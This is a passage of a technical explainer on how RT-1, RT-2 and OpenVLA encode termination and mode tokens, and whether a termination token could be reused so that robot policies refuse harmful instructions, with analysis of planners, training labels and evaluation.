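# Termination and mode tokens in robot action vocabularies as a basis for refusal

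## Robot policies that output tokens, and the different things a stop can mean

Termination tokens and mode tokens are discrete outputs that some learned robot controllers produce alongside their movement commands. A termination token ends the robot's attempt at a task, and a mode token selects what the command controls. In RT-1, a Google robot model from 2022, the mode variable switches between moving the arm, moving the wheeled base and ending the attempt. Engineers added these outputs for ordinary control. They matter for safety because a robot that outputs only actions cannot refuse a harmful request in words, and a token that already means "stop" is an obvious candidate for signaling refusal.

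### From camera image to action token

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions. The name comes from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models that answer questions about images in text to write robot actions as if these were another language. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as a VLA only if it builds on at least one large pretrained vision or language model. RT-1, with 35 million parameters, is a borderline case by that test, but RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters (*OpenVLA*, 2024), both adopted its action format.

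The survey uses "action token" broadly, to include written plans and computer code. In RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA, an action token is only a token that the robot's software reads as a number or a discrete command, never as text.

An episode is one attempt at one instruction. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The policy (the trained model that chooses actions) receives the instruction and a first camera image and produces a probability distribution over actions. The robot executes an action sampled from this distribution, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is a control step. RT-1 runs three control steps a second, the largest RT-2 model runs one to three, and OpenVLA runs about six on a single consumer graphics card. People take two to four seconds to do the kind of task RT-1 performs, so an RT-1 episode at human speed would last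 about six to twelve steps. Many newer policies predict an action chunk, which is a sequence of actions for several future control steps.

These models learn by imitation. For RT-1, human operators steered 13 robots with virtual-reality remotes over 17 months, mostly in mock-ups of office kitchens, and recorded about 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 instructions, such as "place water bottle upright". Every demonstration in the training set is a success. Training adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to the tokens that match the demonstrator's movement. If an action consists of $L$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_L$, and the model has images $o$ and instruction $i$, the quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy

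$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(z_j \mid o, i).$$

OpenVLA also conditions each token on the ones before it, but the principle is the same. A correct token adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula has no term for whether the robot should have followed the instruction. Each training step also lowers the probability of any token that is never the correct answer, so a refusal token would need demonstrations in which it is correct.

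### Cutting movement into bins

Movement is continuous and tokens are not. The software therefore cuts the range of each movement dimension into intervals, or bins, and writes each bin as one token. RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA use 256 bins per dimension, which *FAST* (2025), a paper on action tokenization, describes as the most common choice. If a dimension runs from $\ell$ to $u$, the bin width is $\Delta = (u-\ell)/256$. A value $a$ maps to a bin number $k$, and the bin number maps back to a value $\hat a$, as follows:

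$$k = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\left\lfloor \frac{a-\ell}{\Delta} \right\rfloor, \qquad \hat a = \ell + \left(k + \tfrac12\right)\Delta.$$

The floor brackets round down to a whole number, and the clip puts any value outside the range in the nearest end bin. The second formula returns the centre of the bin. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two formulas with the bins numbered from 1.

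Suppose the gripper can move between 50 mm to the left and 50 mm to the right in one control step. Each of the 256 bins is 100/256, or about 0.39 mm, wide. A demonstrator moves the gripper 12 mm to the right, which is 62 mm above the lower limit. Dividing 62 by 0.390625 gives 158.72, so the movement becomes token 158. Converting the token back to the centre of its bin gives $-50 + 158.5 \times 0.390625$, or about 11.91 mm. The robot therefore moves 0.09 mm less than the demonstrator did, a rounding error that is harmless in a single step. A termination command is a label with no range or centre, and its meaning depends on the training data and the robot's software.

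Yi and colleagues note that most current VLAs have dropped bins and predict continuous values directly. Their experiments suggest that this change was not necessary for good control. On RoboCasa, a suite of simulated household tasks, a discrete policy that refines its tokens over several passes succeeded in 53.9% of episodes, against 52.7% for its continuous counterpart. Token vocabularies therefore remain a viable design option, but much of the evidence about refusal comes from continuous-action policies, which have no token to reserve. That evidence applies to an RT-2-style vocabulary only where the result does not depend on the form of the output.

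### Why a policy that emits only actions cannot say no

A chat model refuses by writing a sentence with the same token vocabulary it uses for any other answer, so developers can teach it to refuse without changing the output format.

RT-2's underlying network can write sentences, and it does so when asked an ordinary question about a picture. When the prompt asks for a robot action, however, the software lets the model choose only from valid action tokens, a restriction known as constrained decoding. This is meant to ensure that the robot can execute every output, but it also gives "I will not do that" a probability of zero, however likely the network would otherwise be to produce it. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, a study of two continuous-action VLAs, Karne and Balaji (2026) write that these models "cannot refuse: they output only actions".

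Training also biases policies toward acting. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave an empty instruction to six trained continuous-action policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. Each policy ran 200 episodes, and the arm started to move in every one. Five of the six completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, depending on the policy. Two of the policies also received impossible instructions, such as "paint the cabinet red", and moved the arm in response to those too. The researchers attribute the behaviour to the demonstrations. Each begins with a task instruction and ends when the robot completes the task, and some data pipelines also delete the steps in which the robot stands still. Such a training set contains no example of a robot correctly staying still after receiving an input. This explanation does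 not depend on continuous outputs, and RT-1's demonstrations, which include only successes, have the same gap.

### Refusal and incapacity

Policies also fail at tasks, and failure at a harmful task can look like good judgement. Karne and Balaji found this in OpenVLA-OFT, a continuous-action descendant of OpenVLA. They put a reason in front of kitchen instructions such as "turn on the stove". Some reasons were harmful (the speaker wants to burn the cat's paws) and others harmless (Maria wants the stove warm before she starts dinner). OpenVLA-OFT completed the bare instruction in 19 of 20 episodes. With a reason attached, it completed none of 560, including 140 where the reason was harmless. With twenty filler words instead of a reason, it again succeeded in 19 of 20. The policy failed because it could not handle a full sentence of explanation, not because it recognised harm.

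A test for refusal therefore has to establish that the policy could have done the task. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of scenes that require the same movement and differ only in what makes it dangerous. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a cooktop in the other. A failure in the cooktop scene counts towards safety only if the policy succeeds in the tray scene.

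They also record how far each episode gets. An "attempt" means the gripper has come within 10 cm of the relevant object. A "commit" means the robot or the object has reached a position where the harm is nearly irreversible, and "success" means the robot has completed the hazardous task. A robot that carries the power bank to the burner but fumbles it at the last moment has committed without succeeding, which is a near miss. A robot that refuses by holding still never reaches an attempt.

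Paired scenes alone don't show whether a policy has refused. OpenVLA-OFT performs the plain task and fails when the instruction adds a harmful reason, so it would pass a test that compared only those two cases. But it also fails when the added reason is harmless and of similar length. A failure should count as a refusal only if the policy can make the movement and does make it when equally unfamiliar wording asks for something harmless.

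How one measures inaction also matters. Jang and colleagues gave SmolVLA, one of their six policies, the instruction "do something", and the arm touched nothing in 153 of 200 episodes. It still travelled at least 5 cm in each of those 153 episodes, with a median of 42 cm. Counting only completed tasks, or even contacts, would have meant recording those episodes as restraint.

### Four meanings of "stop"

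Even a deliberate stop can mean several things, and they call for different behaviour afterwards.

A stop can mean that the task is finished. A robot told to "pick iced tea can" has lifted the can off the counter and is free for the next instruction. Brohan and colleagues gave RT-2's termination command this meaning, and the policy should output it "to signal successful completion". When a policy has no such command, observers have to guess whether a stop means completion. *ReViP* (2026), a study of policies that quit before the task is complete, infers that a policy has declared completion when the robot's actions stop changing much. This measure can't distinguish a robot that has finished from one that is waiting.

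A stop can also mean that the robot is waiting. For example, a robot carrying a bottle of wine might pause while someone reaches across the counter for a napkin. The episode continues, new images keep arriving, and the robot may move again at the next control step. The command for this is a hold, which specifies no change in the arm's position and keeps the gripper as it is. Several papers call it a "no-op".

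The gripper's role in a stop is easy to overlook. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted robots running continuous-action policies as they were about to put a wine bottle on a rack. Some policies that had learned to suppress this task left it unfinished by dropping the bottle. Holds are also scarce in training data, partly on purpose. OpenVLA's developers, for example, filtered out no-ops because the policy had learned to copy them and froze.

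A stop can also return control to a planner, which many systems place above the VLA. Asked to put away the snacks, the planner sends "open the top drawer", lets the VLA work, and then takes over to choose the next step. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) calls the rule for returning control a "termination condition" and compares three: a fixed interval, a separate success detector, and the planner's estimate of how long the step will take. The estimate performed worst. Under a fixed interval, control returns to the planner whether or not the drawer is open, so the stop doesn't indicate whether the step succeeded.

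Finally, the robot may decline the instruction. For example, someone might tell it to put cream cheese in the dog's bowl to make the dog ill. The robot can do this but should not, so the task should stay unfinished even if the same instruction arrives again. Whoever sent the instruction also needs to know that the robot stopped because of the request and not because of a jammed gripper. A planner that treats "declined" as "finished" will move on to the next step of a harmful plan, and one that treats it as an ordinary return of control may try again.

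Language models also have an end-of-sequence token, which ends one string of tokens. A robot's string may cover a single control step in the middle of an episode, so this token is not a stop in any of these senses.

The question is whether a token in a robot's action vocabulary can mean "declined", whether demonstrations that pair harmful instructions with the right response could teach a policy to use it, and how much a policy can express with a vocabulary of bins. One proposal is to reuse the termination token that RT-1 and RT-2 already have, so that the policy refuses by ending the episode before it does any harm. A more explicit design adds a separate decline token that would mean only "I will not carry out this instruction". No published version of RT-1 or RT-2 has such a token. The last proposal leaves the vocabulary unchanged and has the policy refuse through ordinary movement commands,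 by holding still or returning the arm to a safe resting position.

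## The termination and mode tokens in RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA

An RT-1 action has eleven parts, an RT-2 action has eight and an OpenVLA action has seven. All three models set the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it opens. RT-1 and RT-2 also have a part that can end the episode, but OpenVLA does not. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) kept a termination part in RT-1-X and RT-2-X, which are new versions of Google's RT-1 and RT-2 trained on data from nine kinds of robot arm.

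| Part of the action | RT-1 | RT-2 | RT-1-X and RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | 3 values | 3 values | 3 values | 3 values |
| Gripper rotation | 3 values | 3 values | 3 values | 3 values |
| Gripper opening | 1 value | 1 value | 1 value | 1 value |
| Base movement | 3 values | none | none | none |
| Ending the episode | one setting of the mode variable | a flag at the start of the string | a separate dimension | none |
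| Total | 11 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

### RT-1's mode variable

RT-1 outputs all eleven values at every control step, including a mode of "arm", "base" or "terminate". Brohan and colleagues let each episode run until the policy output "terminate" or the episode reached a preset step limit.

If someone tells the robot to "open the top drawer", the mode might be "base" for a step or two while the robot drives up to the cabinet, then "arm" while the gripper pulls the handle, and "terminate" once the drawer is open. Terminating is an alternative to moving, so RT-1 cannot select both in one control step.

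RT-1 predicts its eleven values separately, so its choices of mode and arm values do not affect each other. Brohan and colleagues also tested a version that took earlier tokens into account when choosing each new one, as language models normally do. It succeeded on 85% of familiar tasks, against 97% for the standard version, and its network needed 36 milliseconds per action instead of 15. Because the standard version predicts each value separately, it still produces ten movement values when it selects "terminate", and the robot's software has to disregard them.

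RT-1's "terminate" token is not an emergency stop. To keep the robot's timing steady, the software applies each action 280 milliseconds after the camera captures the image that the action is based on. If it handles "terminate" like any other action, the episode ends with the same delay. The developers' model card also lists RT-1 as "not suitable for interaction with humans".

RT-1's "terminate" ends the current episode, which may be an attempt at only one step of a longer request. Brohan and colleagues connected RT-1 to SayCan, a planner that splits a request into simple steps and outputs "done" to end the whole request. For "Bring me two different sodas", one possible plan is to find a Coke, pick it up, bring it over and put it down, then do the same with a Pepsi. The 15 requests in their test took an average of 9.6 steps.

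### RT-2's termination flag

RT-2 controls only the arm, so it does not need a variable that switches between arm and base. Its action is a string of eight numbers in a fixed order:

$$\text{terminate}\quad \Delta p_x\quad \Delta p_y\quad \Delta p_z\quad \Delta r_x\quad \Delta r_y\quad \Delta r_z\quad g$$

Here $\Delta p$ is a change in the gripper's position, $\Delta r$ is a change in its rotation, and $g$ is how far the gripper extends. The leading number is a flag that either continues or ends the episode, and RT-2's developers intended the policy to end an episode only on success.

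In the post announcing RT-2, Brohan and colleagues explain that the flag can terminate the episode "without executing the subsequent commands". In that case, the robot ignores the seven movement numbers that follow. RT-2 generates its numbers in order, as a language model generates words, so it produces the flag that ends or continues the episode before any movement numbers. Brohan and colleagues do not specify what the arm does after termination, such as whether it stays where it is, returns to a resting position or lets go of whatever it is holding.

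In the RT-2 paper, Brohan and colleagues list eight fields for an action, but their example action directly below the list, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has only seven numbers. They kept the example in the conference version, and O'Neill and colleagues repeated it. The overview figure in the conference version shows an even shorter action, with six numbers for position and rotation and none for termination or the gripper.

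The seven-number string has two possible readings. If the leading 1 is the flag, the gripper value is missing. If it is a movement, the flag is missing, and the string encodes a movement along the x axis close to the lower limit for one control step.

Elsewhere, the paper gives five actions, each with a short written plan. All five actions have eight numbers and begin with 1. In response to "Bring me a drink", for example, the model writes the plan "pick 7up can" and the action 1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127. The number 143 is about 12% of the way from the middle of the x range to its upper limit. The numbers 129 and 123 are close to the middle of the y and z ranges, and the gripper value, 127, is near the middle of its range.

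These examples confirm the length of the string. They also suggest that 1 means "continue", since each plan describes a movement the robot is about to make. However, the paper's description of the format does not define the value, and SimplerEnv, a set of simulated test scenes for robot policies, uses the opposite convention. Its interface sets the termination value to 1 when the episode should end and to 0 otherwise. A developer who retrained the flag with the wrong convention would teach the robot to continue when it should stop.

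### How bin numbers become tokens

Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 from two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, which divide text into tokens differently. PaLI-X has a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so bin 143 uses the token for the number 143. PaLM-E lacks such a set, so the researchers reassigned its 256 least used tokens to represent the bins.

The RT-2 paper describes 256 action tokens and no extra one for termination. The termination flag therefore appears to share its token with a bin, and that token signals termination only in the flag's position at the start of the action string. In PaLI-X, the token "1" could be the answer to "How many cans are on the table?", the flag at the start of an action, or the second-lowest bin of a movement.

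The papers differ on how many values the termination field can take. In the RT-2 paper, only the movement dimensions have 256 bins, and termination is a separate discrete command. Brohan and colleagues describe RT-1 as mapping every variable, including the mode variable, to 256 bins, and O'Neill and colleagues also describe 256 bins along all eight dimensions. Taken literally, this would leave 253 of the mode variable's 256 values without a meaning. These spare values might carry other messages, but the papers do not explain how the robot's software would treat them.

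RT-2 can work without a termination field. For Language Table, a simulated environment in which a robot pushes objects around a table, the developers trained a smaller version whose actions each consist of two integers between −10 and 10. These specify where the tip of the arm should move in two dimensions. None of the 441 possible actions ends the episode.

### Constrained decoding

RT-2 receives robot tasks as questions of the form "What action should the robot take to [task instruction]?" Such a prompt triggers constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output to valid action tokens.

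Let $p(z)$ be the probability that the network gives to token $z$, and let $A$ be the set of permitted tokens. Sampling only from $A$ replaces $p$ with

$$p'(z) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(z)}{\sum_{v \in A} p(v)} & \text{if } z \in A, \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a user gives RT-2 a harmful instruction, and the network assigns a probability of 0.90 to "I", as the start of "I can't do that", 0.08 to the flag value for "continue", and 0.02 to the value for "terminate". Constrained decoding removes "I" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.10. The robot continues with probability 0.8 and terminates with probability 0.2.

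Constrained decoding preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens, so continuing remains four times as likely as terminating. A model that has learned to refuse in conversation will therefore not automatically end the episode when it has to answer in action tokens. It would also need to learn to associate harmful instructions with the termination value.

Training also makes RT-2 less likely to produce words on robot tasks. O'Neill and colleagues report that RT-2's loss covers all possible language tokens, while RT-1's covers only its bins. Each robot demonstration therefore teaches RT-2 to answer a robot-action question with a number rather than a word. RT-2 can still write sentences because its developers mixed the robot demonstrations with image captions and question-and-answer examples from the original vision-language models' training data.

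One experimental version of RT-2 writes a plan in words before each action. The developers made it by training a PaLM-E version for a few hundred additional steps on examples that include such plans. Given "I'm hungry", the model writes "pick rxbar chocolate" and then eight numbers. The software must permit ordinary words for the plan, but the paper does not describe how it switches between the two vocabularies. Only the numbers control the robot, so if the model wrote "I should not do this" and then eight ordinary numbers, the arm would still move unless the developers had added software to check the plan.

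### What RT-X kept and OpenVLA left out

To combine data from different robots, O'Neill and colleagues converted every action to seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. The conversion is approximate. Some datasets record a change in position and others an absolute position or a velocity, so the same seven numbers can produce very different motions on two robots. A termination command has no units or coordinates, so in principle it can mean the same thing on every robot. The paper describes an eighth dimension of the models' output for termination, but it does not explain how the researchers obtained termination labels for each dataset.

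*OpenVLA* uses the same seven movement values without the eighth dimension. Its bins cover the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, instead of running from the smallest to the largest value as in RT-2, so a few extreme recordings don't make all the bins wider.

In RT-1's data, recorded gripper movements along the x axis run from about −2.02 to 3.00 in the dataset's units, but 98% of them lie between −0.233 and 0.181. Dividing the full range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.0196 wide. Dividing the narrower range makes each bin about 0.0016 wide, which is twelve times finer.

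OpenVLA's developers also had to find tokens for these 256 bins, but the tokenizer for Llama 2, its language model, reserves only 100 "special tokens" for new uses. They followed the method used for PaLM-E and overwrote the 256 least-used tokens, which are the last 256 in Llama's vocabulary. This apparently left the 100 reserved tokens free, so lack of space was not the reason they omitted termination.

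OpenVLA predicts action tokens from an image and an instruction, and its training loss covers only the action tokens. Each control step has seven of these tokens, all specifying movement, so the loss does not cover any choice about whether to continue. The developers went through the dataset 27 times and found that performance on real robots kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the action tokens correctly. A model could reach that accuracy without learning anything explicit about when an episode should end.

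### How the training data mark the end of an episode

Google has released 87,212 episodes of RT-1 data. According to the dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the action at each step consists of 13 numbers. Seven describe the gripper's movement, rotation and opening, and three describe the base. The remaining three are whole numbers in a field called "terminate_episode".

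The three whole numbers could represent a variable with three settings, where a 1 in one position might mean "arm", in another "base", and in the remaining one "terminate". A released specification for the trained policy supports this interpretation because it has a field with the same name and size. The catalogue describes several of the movement fields but not this one, so it does not establish which position means "terminate".

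The available descriptions also do not specify who or what set the termination label, or at which step. Operators recorded the demonstrations by moving a remote to control the gripper and using a joystick to drive the base. Brohan and colleagues describe these controls but do not mention a termination button. An operator may have marked when the task was complete, or software may have added the label to the last step of each recording.

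If an operator labelled the termination steps, the policy would learn from a person's judgement that the robot had finished the task. With automatic labels, it would learn only where the recording stopped, which could be several steps after the robot finished. In either case, RT-1's examples of termination all came from successful attempts, like the rest of its training data.

The released data also include ratings of whole episodes, with names such as "success", "already_success", "feasible" and "undesirable". The catalogue lists them as crowd ratings but does not define them. The rating "already_success" might refer to an instruction such as "close the middle drawer" when the drawer is already closed, so the robot should terminate immediately. "Feasible" and "undesirable" come closest to labels for instructions that the robot should not carry out, but "undesirable" could equally describe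 a clumsy movement. None of these ratings is part of the action that the policy learns to output.

OpenVLA's data conversion discards the termination field. Its training data come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection assembled by O'Neill and colleagues that includes RT-1's demonstrations. An OpenVLA action contains only the seven gripper values, and published statistics for the RT-1 data in this format also contain seven. The conversion therefore drops six of the original 13 values: three for the base and three for termination.

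It is less clear whether the conversion keeps the steps that carried a termination label. If it does, OpenVLA learns to copy the movement values recorded at those steps, even though the original action was to end the episode. A developer could restore the label without much difficulty by creating a new termination target from the "is_last" field, which separately marks the last step of each episode in the RT-1 data.

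### What happens when the policy terminates

A termination token has an effect only if a program responds to it. On Google's robots, "terminate" ended RT-1's control loop. Google Research's public *robotics transformer* repository includes several trained models and a test for the action tokenizer, so outside developers can examine how RT-1 encodes its actions. The repository's summary lists the model's components and testing tools but does not mention the software that controlled the physical robots.

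Outside researchers can test such policies in SimplerEnv instead. Its interface converts a policy's output into three numbers for position, three for rotation, one for the gripper and one for termination. The simulator accepts only the first seven, so the termination value can end the episode only if the evaluation program reads it separately.

*SimplerEnv MS3*, a version for the ManiSkill3 simulator, includes a short sample program that runs until the simulator reports that an episode is "truncated", which normally means that it has reached its time limit. The program does not act on a second value, "terminated", which comes from the simulator and not from the policy. Because the program sends random movements to demonstrate the interface, it does not show how a full evaluation of RT-1 responds to a termination token. A researcher would have to check RT-1's evaluation code to find out.

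For tasks with several parts, SimplerEnv has a command that moves the simulation to the next subtask, though the simulator may also move on automatically after a set number of steps. An evaluation program that issued this command whenever a policy terminated would treat every termination as completion, even one meant as a refusal.

OpenVLA has no action that ends an episode, so something outside the model must end it. In simulation, a step limit or a check that the robot has completed the task can do this. On a physical robot, the operator can also set a time limit, but without a simulator to track the position of every object, a person usually has to judge whether the robot has succeeded and stop it if something goes wrong.

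Until one of these happens, OpenVLA keeps receiving images and producing seven tokens at each control step. At its usual rate of about six steps a second, a 30-second limit would allow about 180 actions. If the instruction is harmful, a success check ends the episode only after the robot has done the harm, and a step limit lets the robot keep trying until it reaches the limit. A person can intervene earlier, but only if they are watching and recognize the danger in time.

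## The case for reusing the termination token as a refusal

The simplest way to let RT-1 or RT-2 refuse is to train the policy to output "terminate" at the first control step whenever the instruction is harmful. The episode would then end before the arm moved. No paper appears to have proposed or tested this, so the case for it rests on what is known about the two models.

The closest published methods work differently. Jang and colleagues trained a continuous-action policy to hold still when its instruction specified no task, so the arm stayed still while the episode continued. Chen and colleagues put a judge model outside the policy. When the judge rejects what the robot is about to do, it substitutes a "refusal-mode action". Karne and Balaji observe that most checks on harmful requests are also outside the policy.

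To reuse the termination token as a refusal, a developer would have to change the training data, but not the network, the tokenizer or the decoder. RT-1 and RT-2 can already output the token, and on Google's robots it ended RT-1's control loop. RT-2's constrained decoding permits the token, and RT-2 outputs it before any movement number.

The proposal also suits what RT-2 learned from the web. Brohan and colleagues expected web data to transfer concepts to the robot, but not to teach it new motions. RT-2 could follow instructions such as "push coke can on top of heart", although the robot demonstrations contained nothing like them. Ending an episode requires no new motion, so the model only has to connect a concept, such as "this would hurt someone", with a command it already uses. Robot training may weaken that connection, however. In the policies that Karne and Balaji studied, the model's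 internal activity distinguished harmful from harmless instructions less clearly after robot training than before.

Refusing by termination also requires only one correct choice, whereas a policy that refuses by holding still must choose to hold at every control step until the time limit. At three steps a second, a 30-second limit means 90 choices. If the policy made each one correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would stay still for the full 30 seconds only about 40% of the time.

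### What a training example would look like

Here are two possible training targets in RT-2's format for the same kitchen scene, assuming that 1 means "continue" and 0 means "terminate".

| Instruction | Target at the first control step | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick 7up can" | 1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127 | The arm starts to move |
| "Place the 7up can on the lit burner" | 0 128 128 128 128 128 128 127 | The episode ends |

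The first string is a real RT-2 output for picking up a 7up can, and the second is invented. If the software ignores everything after the termination flag, the last seven numbers of the second string have no effect, and the developer could leave them out of the training loss. Setting them near the middle of each range is a sensible precaution in case the software does execute them, provided the middle corresponds to no movement.

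Such examples would take little work to make. For an ordinary demonstration, an operator must steer a robot through the whole task, but a refusal at the first control step needs only one image, one instruction and one string. A developer could take the opening image of an existing demonstration and write a harmful instruction for it. Keeping the original harmless example as well would push the model to base its output on the instruction, since the image is the same in both.

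Jang and colleagues built their training data in a similar way. During training, they replaced each sample's instruction with an empty string, a vague sentence or random letters 15% of the time, and the target for those samples was to hold still.

### The clash between completion and refusal

The main objection is that the token already means success, both in RT-2's design and in RT-1's training data.

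The network predicts the termination token from an image and an instruction, so it can learn to output the token both for completed tasks and for refusals. When a task is complete, the image shows that the robot has done what the instruction asked. When the robot should refuse, the instruction is harmful and the robot has not yet done anything. However, the software that receives the token cannot distinguish a refusal from a completed task.

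SayCan, the planner that Google used with RT-1, shows what can go wrong. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), a language model scores how useful each available skill would be as the next step, and a value function estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at it from its current state. SayCan runs the skill with the highest product of the two scores, adds the skill's description to the list of steps so far, and repeats this until it selects "done". A skill can end itself with a "terminate" action, but SayCan adds it to the list whether or not it succeeded.

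Suppose someone asks the robot to put a dishwasher tablet in a white bowl and take the bowl to a toddler. The policy refuses the step "place the tablet into the white bowl" by terminating immediately, but SayCan still adds the step to its list. The language model then scores the next step as if the tablet were in the bowl. It might give "pick up the white bowl" a score of 0.80 and repeating the previous step 0.05. SayCan multiplies each score by the robot's chance of success. If that chance is 90% for both steps, the results are 0.72 and 0.045, so the robot picks up the bowl. It delivers the bowl empty, and SayCan selects "done". The toddler is safe, but the record shows a completed request, and nobody learns that the robot refused part of it.

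A mistaken refusal could be more dangerous. If a plan has the robot move a towel off a burner and then turn on the stove, and the policy wrongly refuses to move the towel, the planner still goes on to the step of turning on the stove. The value function would not prevent this, because it estimates whether the robot can turn the knob, which does not depend on where the towel is.

Brohan and colleagues ran RT-1 inside SayCan but do not describe any message from RT-1 telling the planner how a step had ended. In their test of 15 requests, SayCan produced a correct plan for 13 (87%) and the robot completed 10 (67%), so about three requests failed despite a correct plan. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that when a skill fails, "the necessary feedback may not be available" to the planner, and a refusal would go unreported in the same way.

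Adding a success detector would solve only part of the problem. It would show that the tablet was not in the bowl, but not why, so the planner might reasonably try again. If the policy refused each attempt independently with probability 0.9, it would have a 41% chance of carrying out the instruction at least once in five attempts.

The same ambiguity could distort later training. *SEES* (2026) describes a system that splits household tasks into short steps, finds the steps that fail most often and retrains continuous-action policies on them in simulation. The system moves on to the next step when the policy signals termination, and records a failure if the time limit passes first. It would therefore count a refusal by immediate termination as a success and a refusal by holding still as a failure. If the policy refused by holding still often enough, the system would train it to perform the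 step it had refused.

### How rare termination labels are

A second objection is that policies see too few examples of termination to learn it well. RT-2's format uses 8 tokens per step, so if only the last step carries a termination label, that label is 1 token in $8T$ for an episode of $T$ steps, or 1 in 320 for a 40-step episode.

The RT-1 paper does not report how many steps its episodes last. At human speed, an episode would take 6 to 12 steps, so at eight tokens per step the termination label would be 1 token in 48 to 96. RT-1 has eleven values per step instead of eight, so a 40-step episode would have 1 termination label in 440 values.

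These figures overstate the problem, because seven of the eight numbers in each RT-2 action describe movement and are not alternatives to the termination flag. Among the flags alone, 1 in 40 is "terminate". Still, a policy that never terminated would predict 39 of the 40 flags correctly and could get 319 of the 320 tokens right, an overall accuracy of 99.7%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the failure.

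Developers can compensate by giving termination labels more weight in the training loss. Suppose that, among situations that look the same to the model, a fraction $p$ call for termination. If each termination label counts $w$ times as much as a "continue" label, the probability that minimizes the loss is

$$p_w = \frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)}.$$

A weight of 39 would balance the two labels in the 40-step example. In a situation where termination is right 10% of the time, this weight would raise the model's probability of terminating from 0.10 to about 0.81. Reweighting therefore makes the policy more likely to stop in uncertain situations, but it does not make it better at distinguishing the situations that call for a stop.

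Refusals would be less rare than these figures suggest, because they all occur at the first control step. Suppose a developer adds one harmful example for every ten ordinary 40-step episodes. Only 11 of the resulting 401 flags would be "terminate", but at the first step the share would be 1 in 11. Without the added examples, "terminate" would be the right answer at the first step only when the task was already complete.

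### How well policies learn when to stop

Two experiments suggest that models can learn to stop reliably despite having few examples. Both concern completion, and neither used an RT-2-style robot policy.

*SEES* adds a termination head, a small extra network that estimates whether the current step is complete, to a continuous-action policy. It freezes the policy and trains only the head, using soft labels that rise from 0 to 1 over 32 frames centred on the moment of completion, rather than labelling a single frame as the end. The rarer "complete" labels get up to 50 times the normal weight. In use, the head stops the robot only after estimating at least a 95% probability of completion for three control steps in a row.

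The head was tested on 243 attempts at individual steps from 100 simulated runs of two household tasks. For comparison, a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, classified each step as complete or incomplete from camera images.

| Measure | Termination head | Vision-language judge |
|---|---|---|
| Telling success from failure (macro-F1) | 94.0% | 59.9% |
| False reports of success | 3.3% | 17.7% |
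| Average timing error | 10.8 control steps | 112.6 control steps |
| Identifying where a run first failed | 92.0% | 45.0% |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to successful and failed attempts. The head was better on every measure, which suggests that a robot policy's internal features contain good information about when a task is complete. But the head has its own output, training loss and threshold, so this result does not show that a token in the policy's action vocabulary would work as well. The head also could not prevent all movement, because it needs three control steps to confirm a stop.

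Before any retraining, dividing tasks into steps with separate stopping points reduced success on familiar multi-step tasks from 10.2% to 9.5% for one policy and from 20.4% to 17.6% for another. The developers suggest that the additional stopping decisions may be partly responsible.

In the other experiment, reported in *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve grid puzzles by producing a complete list of moves from a single starting image. They reused the language model's end-of-message token as the stop signal. Unlike in RT-2, this token ends the episode, because the model outputs the whole plan as one sequence.

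Each training puzzle supplied one stop example, weighted the same as every other example. The model could make up to 64 decisions per puzzle. A correct stop came immediately after the model solved the puzzle.

| Puzzle | Moves per stop example in training | Correct stop | Early stop | Late stop | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake: reach a goal without falling into holes | About 40 | 92.5% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
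| Maze: find a path between walls | About 35 | 97.0% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| MiniBehavior: pick up a printer and put it on a table | About 160 | 90.3% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

In FrozenLake, stop examples were about as rare as termination flags would be in 40-step robot episodes, and the model stopped correctly more than 92% of the time without reweighting. The rarity of the label does not fully explain the errors, because late stops were 30 times as common in FrozenLake as in Maze, which had a similar proportion of stop examples. These puzzles are much simpler than a real kitchen, where a gripper can slip or an object can block the camera's view, but the results weaken the objection that a rare termination label is too hard to learn.

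The early stops matter more for the reuse proposal. In these experiments they are ordinary mistakes on harmless puzzles, but if the same token also meant refusal, an observer could not tell such a mistake from a deliberate refusal.

### Could timing separate a refusal from a completion?

A defender of the proposal could reply that refusal and completion would occur at different times. A robot can't normally finish a task before it moves, so the software could treat termination at the first control step as a refusal and any later termination as completion. This rule would need only a step counter, not a new token.

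The rule fails when the task is already complete. If a robot is told to close a drawer that is already shut, it would be correct to terminate immediately, but the software would report a refusal. A success detector could check the drawer, but it would have to be reliable, and the general vision-language judge in the *SEES* test was often unreliable.

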